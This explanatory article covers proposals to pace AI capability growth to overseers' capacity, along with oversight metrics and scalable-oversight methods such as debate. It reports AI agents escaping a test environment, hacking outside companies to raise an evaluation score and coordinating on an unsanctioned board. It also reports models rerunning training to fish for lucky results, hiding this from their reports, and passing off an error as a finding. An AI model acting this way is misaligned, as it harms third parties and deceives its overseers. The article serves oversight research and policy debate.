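# Pacing AI progress to the capacity of its human overseers

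## What does it mean to pace AI to its human overseers?

Pacing AI to its human overseers is a proposal in AI governance that developers make their AI systems more capable only as fast as overseers become able to check them. An overseer is anyone who evaluates, reviews or supervises an AI system or its outputs, inside or outside the company that builds it. Developers would deliberately set the speed of progress, which could be fast as long as overseers keep up but would have to be slow when they don't.

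### Where human judgement enters

Different people check an AI system at different stages. During training, companies pay raters to compare a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, the model learns to produce the kind of answers that raters prefer. Other methods use an AI to grade answers against principles that people write. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human as fast becoming the weak link in this process, because outputs grow longer and more complex with every model generation. If a rater who is short of time prefers an answer that only looks good, the model learns to produce more answers like it.

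Before an AI model is released, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and measure dangerous skills. Some work for the developer and others for outside organisations. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

Inside the companies, engineers also review code, including the code that goes into building the next model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote this code themselves until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) wrote and edited whole files. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code that the company merges into its systems, Scientific American reports, and the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few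 years ago. This leaves far more code to review. Some people already find human review a bottleneck, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, and Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer over every proposed change.

When something goes wrong, people investigate. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two staff members of the testing organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that lasted several days and that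 the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

Finally, regulators can keep a model off the market. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were out of service for several weeks in 2026 while the company made them comply with US export controls.

### Demand, capacity and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of a process as the extent to which a person or organisation understands it and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by checking AI-written work for errors. The paper defines the term for AI research and development, but the definition fits the supervision of a finished model just as well. The amount of oversight therefore depends on how well all these people understand and control the process, not only on how many of them there are.

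*Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to supply it, which covers both understanding (enough expertise to follow what is going on) and resources such as staff, time and monitoring tools. *Achieved oversight* is the part that people actually carry out. The *oversight gap* is the difference between demand and achieved oversight. When demand exceeds capacity, the gap has two parts:

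gap = (demand − capacity) + (capacity − achieved oversight)

These quantities have no common unit, so nobody can yet do the subtraction with actual numbers. The split is still useful because the two parts need different remedies.

Organisations sometimes forgo oversight that they could perform, and Chan and colleagues name two causes, cost and negligence. Suppose a swimming pool needs two lifeguards and employs two, both well trained. The manager has put one on the ticket desk to save a wage, and the other is looking at his phone. Capacity meets demand, but achieved oversight is close to nothing. A third lifeguard or better training would leave the swimmers no safer.

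AI affects both how much oversight is needed and how much people can provide. If it takes over routine coding, researchers have more time for checking, and agents leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. But Chan and colleagues add that researchers may spend the freed time making models more capable, which increases the need for oversight again.

The timing of human review also matters. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that picks an outside software component for a program, then writes the parts and tests that rely on it. A developer who reviews the result afterwards may see at once that the choice was bad, but undoing it by then means rebuilding much of the program. If the agent stops earlier, the developer may not yet know enough to judge. Reichel and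 colleagues therefore want the agent to pause when people have enough information and can still change the outcome. Their paper is a research agenda based on a review of 20 sources about slowing down software development, most of which assume that people write the code. Experiments have yet to show whether such pauses work.

The OpenAI incident shows the same problem at a larger scale. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider meaning only after an audit in July. The engineers were competent to interpret the evidence, but very little changed in those two months.

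### The proposal as a rule

Under the proposal, AI capability may rise to the next level only when overseers meet a stated standard. Similarly, a pool manager may admit another fifty swimmers only once another lifeguard is in the chair and watching.

For AI, somebody would have to divide capability into levels, write the standard, test the overseers against it and hold developers back until the overseers pass. Suppose reviewers had to find, within a week, nine in ten of the faults that testers had planted in a model's code. The developer could move on only once the reviewers met this standard, which might happen straight away or never, so the rule doesn't set the length of the wait.

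Setting any such standard means deciding how much oversight is enough, and people will disagree about that. Oversight costs money and can slow research. Chan and colleagues accept that different actors would strike this balance differently, so they study changes in demand for oversight rather than its absolute level. Whoever writes a standard will still have to choose an absolute level.

A pause differs from pacing because it holds capability still however good the overseers are, and unless somebody attaches a condition for ending it, their progress doesn't affect when it ends. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts a temporary pause first among its options for US regulation. Companies would stop improving their frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and might have to use all their computing power to serve customers.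 Lifland and colleagues regard this as a stopgap until better measures are ready. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a halt would be a blunder if development later resumed in worse circumstances. For Leicht, pacing means going faster when society is comfortable with its security and resilience, and slower when it is not.

Other plans give overseers a set amount of extra time, however well they use it. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose shifting computing power away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year, which they expect to be too short on its own.

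The rule also differs from the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind have published. Under these frameworks, a company commits to adding safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company adds filters and guards the model more closely against theft. These conditions concern the model and its safeguards, so a company could meet them even while its own reviewers understood less and less of what they were reviewing.

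Leicht's "safety gates", standards that a developer must meet before going further, come closer. So does the fourth option of Lifland and colleagues, a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors, such as 1 percent existential risk per month. Both proposals are conditional and have no end date. But the assessors would be judging how dangerous the AI is, and Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective and that the scheme may be hard to carry out competently. The conditional rule would first test whether the assessors are competent to make that judgment.

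### Three ways to close the gap

One way to raise overseers' capacity is to give them AI tools. An AI system might list the likely faults in a long report, break a hard question into parts that a person can check, or argue against another AI's answer. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. Shi and colleagues study a related hope, called complementarity, that if people and models make different mistakes, together they could judge better than either does alone. In their tests, people and models did make different mistakes. But overseers can come to depend on the judgement they are supposed to check. The raters who had an AI assistant corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose.

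Cognitive enhancement would improve the overseers themselves. It includes drugs that sharpen attention, electrical brain stimulation, implants that connect the brain to a computer and, in the much longer term, genetic selection. Enhancement could make overseers less dependent on AI, since a person who can follow a difficult proof unaided doesn't have to trust an AI's summary of it. But it is slow compared with AI development. A medical treatment goes through years of trials before healthy people can use it, and a genetically selected child would take decades to become an expert, while AI companies release new models several times a year.

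Staged release mainly reduces the demand on overseers. A developer gives access to a capability step by step, by model size, user group or permitted use, so that overseers meet a few of its problems before they meet all of them. Fortune reports that OpenAI recently delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Restricting customers does little for overseers inside the company, however, because the model may already be in use there. Anthropic's promise to keep each new frontier model away from capability research for 14 days is an attempt to stage internal use too. Häggström (2026) quotes and derides that promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

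### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essays

Calls to slow AI down are older than any of these schemes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but the laboratories carried on.

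The next prominent letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was published by employees of frontier AI companies in late July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. An early version carried 1,171 names, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*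 notes. After the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly said on a podcast that AI development might need pacing so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios.

Amodei (2026) then argued for pacing at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same inclinations and greater abilities might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps in response. Companies would admit embedded evaluators,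 outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees; companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits; and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The essay also discusses how to use the extra time. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal failed because it had no good answer to that question. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, or deceive or cheat to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about how such behaviour arises. Amodei compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of that work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. The public would also have more time to deliberate.

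The main dispute is over how much a year or two can achieve. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and prefers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and outlines principles for a law that would set speed limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. The objection applies equally to the conditional rule, since a developer that wrote the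 standard for its own overseers could make it easy to meet.

These letters and essays tie the pace of AI to safety work in general. The July signatories list stronger oversight as one use of the time gained, alongside handling emerging risks and developing security measures. Altman wanted time for society to adapt. Amodei wants time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm that companies have done so. None of them would require AI progress to wait until the evaluators have shown they can do their job.

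A test of safety work and a test of overseers could give opposite answers. A developer might train a better-behaved model whose reasoning its reviewers can no longer follow. A test of safety work could let that developer proceed, while a test of overseers would hold it back. The results would be reversed for a developer whose model has many faults that its reviewers reliably catch. Rosenbacke and colleagues come closer to testing overseers. They ask laboratories to publish how long they take to build and how long they take to check, but they don't ask anyone to slow down. Reichel and colleagues do tie the pace to human oversight, but their scheme makes an agent in a software project wait for the human, and the next frontier model could still arrive on schedule.

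## How fast is the need for oversight growing?

If AI capability is allowed to rise only when overseers are ready, the length of the wait depends on how fast the need for oversight grows and how fast people can add capacity. Nobody can measure this need directly, but researchers publish related measures that are all rising quickly: the length of the tasks that models can complete, their scores on combined benchmarks, and the amount of work that agents produce inside AI companies.

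### Longer tasks

METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

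*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) had found that time horizons on its original set of tasks doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025.

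The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also couldn't rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

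Equal proportional increases in task length can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A longer time horizon increases the need for oversight when people have to read and judge the longer work. If automatic tests can show whether the work is correct, a 27-hour task may need little more human attention than a one-hour task. The steepest gains METR has measured are on tasks that can be checked this way, and models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI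 evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests and weighing arguments is much of what overseers do, so these weaknesses limit how much models can help them.

AI models have much shorter time horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate the length of tasks that models should complete 80 percent of the time, then compared the estimates with what OpenAI and Google had measured on their own staff's requests. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Critics replied that some real requests may be impossible for any agent, and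 that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead.

Other OpenAI data suggest the internal trend is still fairly steep. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in March, and 35 percent of tasks twice as long in October. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the horizon more than doubled in those seven months.

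### Higher scores

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. In September 2026, the group estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 a year later.

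The index is useful for ranking models and seeing whether progress has sped up, but its points don't convert into hours of checking. Nobody can say whether a model at 174 needs twice as much oversight as one at 154, ten times as much, or less because it makes fewer mistakes. The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI tested several measures for acceleration, and those that showed it mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer.

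Public scores also leave out models that companies use only internally. METR examined such models at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

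### More work to check

The volume of agent work is a fairly direct measure of a reviewer's load. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. If a researcher spends two hours of an eight-hour day checking agents, those two hours have to cover almost 25 hours of agent work, or about five minutes for each hour.

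The amount of text has grown faster still. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (words or pieces of words) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Some teams no longer write code themselves. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a software product in which agents wrote every line, including the tests. The team estimated that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

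Most AI-generated text doesn't need careful review. Agents produce drafts that they discard and logs that nobody opens. A single command that deletes a company's records deserves more attention than a thousand lines of code for a throwaway chart. Token counts therefore probably overstate the growth in demand for oversight.

Agents now need less help per task. EconoTimes reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks completed without human help doubled to 46 percent between March and October, so the share that failed or needed a person fell from 77 to 54 percent. But if researchers give agents 43 percent more of these tasks, the number that fail or need a person returns to its March level. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these tasks there were, but overall agent use grew far more than 43 percent over the period.

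### How many people are checking?

Overseers are harder to count than tokens. The staff of outside evaluators and public AI security institutes are the easiest to identify, but many more people oversee AI as part of another job, such as engineers who review an agent's code. A company could double its safety team while its engineers stopped reading the code they approve, so a useful count would have to include hours spent on oversight as well as people. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how many researchers they employ and how those researchers spend their time.

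There are few outside evaluators compared with the work they take on. METR's November update, on which much of the public debate about AI progress relies, names 11 contributors. The work also grows as models improve, because someone has to time people on the new, longer tasks. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. This part of an evaluator's job doubles when the time horizon doubles. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

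The best evidence on review inside companies comes from ordinary software firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how work changed at firms that had adopted them with how it changed at firms that had not yet. AI agents made engineers more productive at coding, but output rose by less than coding productivity because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code changes for revision.

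Longer reviews could mean that reviewers are being more careful or falling behind. The larger share of revisions suggests that much of the extra work was necessary. These firms kept reviewing and accepted the delay, but a frontier company racing its competitors may be more tempted to skip the review.

### How good would the tools have to be?

Some arithmetic shows how much of the growth overseers could absorb. A doubling every 3.6 months is 12 ÷ 3.6, or 3.3, doublings a year, which makes about a tenfold increase. Assume for the moment that oversight demand grows in step with the time horizon. Capacity can be treated as a product:

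capacity = people × skill × leverage of tools

Skill is how much a person can check properly in an hour unaided, and leverage is how many times more the same person can check with tools. Now assume that the number of overseers grows by 50 percent a year and their skill by 20 percent. Both rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements. Together they multiply capacity by 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, so the tools have to supply the rest:

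10.1 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 5.6

The tools would have to become 5.6 times as effective every year. Without better tools, AI would have to slow down until its time horizon grew only 1.8-fold a year, doubling about every 14 months. If nobody slowed AI and the tools stayed the same, overseers who could check everything today could check 18 percent of what was needed after one year and 3 percent after two.

The answer changes with the assumed growth rates:

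| Growth in headcount per year | Growth in skill per year | Yearly gain needed from tools | Doubling time people could match without better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 7.6 times | 30 months |
| 50% | 0% | 6.7 times | 21 months |
| 50% | 20% | 5.6 times | 14 months |
| 100% | 20% | 4.2 times | 9.5 months |
| 100% | 50% | 3.4 times | 7.6 months |

Hiring alone could match the current pace only if the number of overseers grew about tenfold each year, and new overseers need someone to train them. Even if the number of overseers doubled and each became 50% more skilled every year, their tools would still have to improve more than threefold a year.

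The assumption about demand matters more than the ones about people. If horizons doubled every 7 months, as in METR's earlier trend, demand would grow 3.3-fold a year and tools would need to improve only 1.8-fold. The result would be about the same if horizons kept their current pace but demand doubled only once for every two doublings of the horizon. If demand doubled once for every four, the assumed growth in people and skill would be just about enough. Automatic tests might slow the growth of demand that much for routine code. For research whose results no test can verify, demand could grow faster than the horizon.

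### When AI does the research

Demand and capacity also affect each other, because the companies are using AI to automate the research that produces the next model. Chan and colleagues describe how this automation could narrow the oversight gap. More capable systems may make fewer errors, which would reduce the demand for oversight. They could also help build better monitoring tools, and a company can watch an agent all day, which human employees would not tolerate. Programming has already changed in a similar way. Programmers once wrote detailed instructions for the processor, but higher-level languages now let them write far more complex programs that still mostly behave as intended.

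Automating research could also widen the gap. AI systems doing research produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people do, and if their results use unfamiliar mathematics, each one takes longer to understand. A company that needs fewer human researchers will have fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may lose skill as they do less research themselves. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, since approving the next training run could mean approving a much larger jump in capability. With very few researchers left, those decisions could fall to a handful of people whom nobody else can question.

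Some of these effects may already be visible. Teams at OpenAI report falling attendance at the office hours they held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them to concentrate on other system improvements. As a result, fewer people may see what their colleagues' experiments are doing. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system, and that agents do very little high-level planning.

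Automation could have its largest effect on the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, judged that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the recent acceleration. If automation doubled the pace again, so that horizons doubled every 1.8 months, then by the same arithmetic tools would have to improve 56-fold a year, and no plausible rate of hiring would make much difference.

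Whether progress will speed up that much is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better models. Based on the METR findings, Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than expected. The second is less certain, because experiments also need computing power, and extra labour achieves little if they have to wait for it. A twofold speed-up has not yet reached that limit, but Davidson thinks a larger one plausibly would.

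## Must overseers be as capable as the AI they oversee?

The case for pacing is strongest if overseers must be as capable as the AI, because then every gain in the AI's capability has to wait for a matching gain in theirs. But people often judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Someone who can't cook can still tell that the soup is burnt. How long AI progress would have to wait therefore depends on how much easier the AI's work is to check than to produce, which varies greatly between kinds of work.

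### Work that is easy to check

Some problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. If an AI is asked for the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number, anyone with a laptop can check its answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two numbers, however capable the AI is. Easy checks are also useful in training. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one.

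Computer-checked proofs are the best example of work that a less capable checker can verify. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. Lean's core program, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel has no mathematical insight, but it can check a proof that no living mathematician could have found.

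In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once, and about 45 percent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can have bugs too, and its developers had to fix one in 2026 that affected its reliability. But one program that many people examine is far easier to trust than hundreds of separate arguments.

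### What a proof checker leaves to people

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to check that the statement is what the author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

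Anyone who knows Lean would spot that mistake quickly, but other statements take much longer to read. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of it, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. Sometimes the Lean code covers less than a reader would expect. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone had to check the code to find this out.

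OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof needed this kind of human check at the highest level. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that a basic version of the theory is mathematically well defined. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). OpenAI took its result to a committee of five experts, who reported on their work in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). In early November, the committee was comparing the definitions in the Lean version with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

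The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Proof checkers do not examine attribution, and the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof depends. The experience persuaded Douglas and colleagues that experts should have a short, fixed period to check such results before publication, though they decided not to delay further releases until physicists had discussed the policy.

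None of the five had to discover the proof, so they didn't need to match the AI that did. But they had to know the field well enough to see that a valid theorem fell slightly short of the announced one. Automatic checking removed most of the work, and only a small number of people could do the rest. If AI produced a hundred such proofs a month, these people would fall behind even though a computer had checked every line.

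### Work without a cheap check

Most research has no equivalent of the Lean kernel. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that no model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

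An earlier round in October, which used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), included a mistake that would be easy to miss. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. GPT-6 Astra set the other models' output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer who checked only that the program ran and the percentages were correct would have approved the result. Catching the error required asking why the runs had failed, which takes much the same skill as designing the experiment properly.

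Reviewers may also need to see more than the finished report. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch AI's staff found the problem by reading the transcripts. Even much more capable reviewers might have missed it if they had seen only the final reports.

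Long-term plans are even harder to oversee. Suppose an AI draws up a ten-year plan to protect a city from floods. Engineers can check that the budget adds up and that the walls would hold back the expected water. The plan's success also depends on how the river, the population and the city's politics change, and judging forecasts of those changes takes about as much knowledge as making them. After ten years anyone could see whether the plan had worked, but the money would already be spent. AI developers face the same difficulty when a change in training affects a model's behaviour only months later and in rare situations. A small trial helps only with effects that appear early. In this kind of work, overseers who are much less capable than the AI can do little more than trust it.

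### Breaking a question into parts

One response is to turn work that people can't check into pieces that they can. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a way to train AI like this in their 2018 paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Their method, iterated amplification, begins with a person and a weak AI model. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page safety report supports its conclusion:

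1. The person divides the question into smaller ones, such as which claims the conclusion depends on and whether chapter three supports the first claim.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers. Together they can handle a harder question than either could alone.
3. The developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, without the person and the copies.
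4. The person starts again with the improved model, which can now answer harder sub-questions.

The model always learns from a team slightly more capable than itself, so the human overseer never has to be as capable as the model. In principle, a person who can judge only short passages could supervise answers about whole libraries.

The method assumes that people can divide hard questions into parts small enough to answer separately. Some judgements may not divide this way. A chess master may see that a position is lost without being able to list the reasons. Each new model also learns from answers that the last one helped produce, so the method assumes that small errors don't build up over the rounds. The 2018 experiments tested the idea on five simple computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a program in place of the person. They showed that the training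 process can work when good ways to divide the problem are known, but left open whether people can find such divisions for questions like the flood plan.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a second method in *AI safety via debate*, also in 2018. Two AI models give opposing answers to a question and take turns arguing, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case. A person decides which model wins, and the developers train both models to win. If a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, the best strategy is to tell the truth.

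Debate saves the judge a lot of reading. Suppose a claim depends on two smaller claims, each of these depends on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The full argument then has about a million claims at the bottom level. In a debate, one model attacks whichever of the two claims at each level it thinks is false, the other defends that claim by dividing it again, and after 20 rounds the judge has to check only one of the million.

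"AI safety via debate" supports the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. It compares the human judge to a computer that must work in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps can grow only as a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve problems in the class P. If one untrusted adviser gives the judge a written proof, the judge can also verify answers to problems in NP, those whose "yes" answers have short proofs. With two advisers who argue against each other, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

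Two opposing advisers can help a judge check a claim that a single adviser could not practically prove. For example, to prove that the first player in a board game can force a win, a single adviser might have to list a reply to every possible move, and the list could be too long for anyone to read. Two advisers can play the game instead. If both play perfectly, the side with the winning strategy wins, and the judge needs to know only the rules.

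The result depends on strong assumptions. Both debaters must play perfectly, which for many of these problems would take an impossible amount of computing. The judge must decide the last small claim correctly, but real people have biases that a skilled debater could exploit. The debaters must also remain opponents, since two models that cooperated could lead the judge to any answer.

### Arguments too large to check

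A dishonest debater can exploit the fact that real opponents are imperfect by building an argument with so many steps that nobody can find the false one, not even an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. The honest debater has run a quick test which shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater splits the claim into two parts, that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. The honest debater has to attack one part without knowing where the factor is, and loses if the part attacked is true. For a 600-digit number, the debate would halve the range about a thousand times, and the honest debater would have to guess right every time.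 In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but a dispute about economic policy or an AI's motives may have no such test.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial answer in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. Their method applies to questions that can be settled by an explicit procedure of manageable length, which may include steps that rely on human judgement. The honest debater can run the whole procedure and find exactly where the opponent departs from it. It can win with a reasonable amount of computing even against an opponent that uses exponentially more, and the judge checks only a few steps. But the method doesn't help with knowledge that nobody can write out as a procedure, such as a chess master's sense that a position is lost.

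The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. One model, the prover, divides its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. The prover then has to choose a part and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each half a probability that reflects its uncertainty instead of having to guess where the factor is. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't reliably show that the estimate is wrong.

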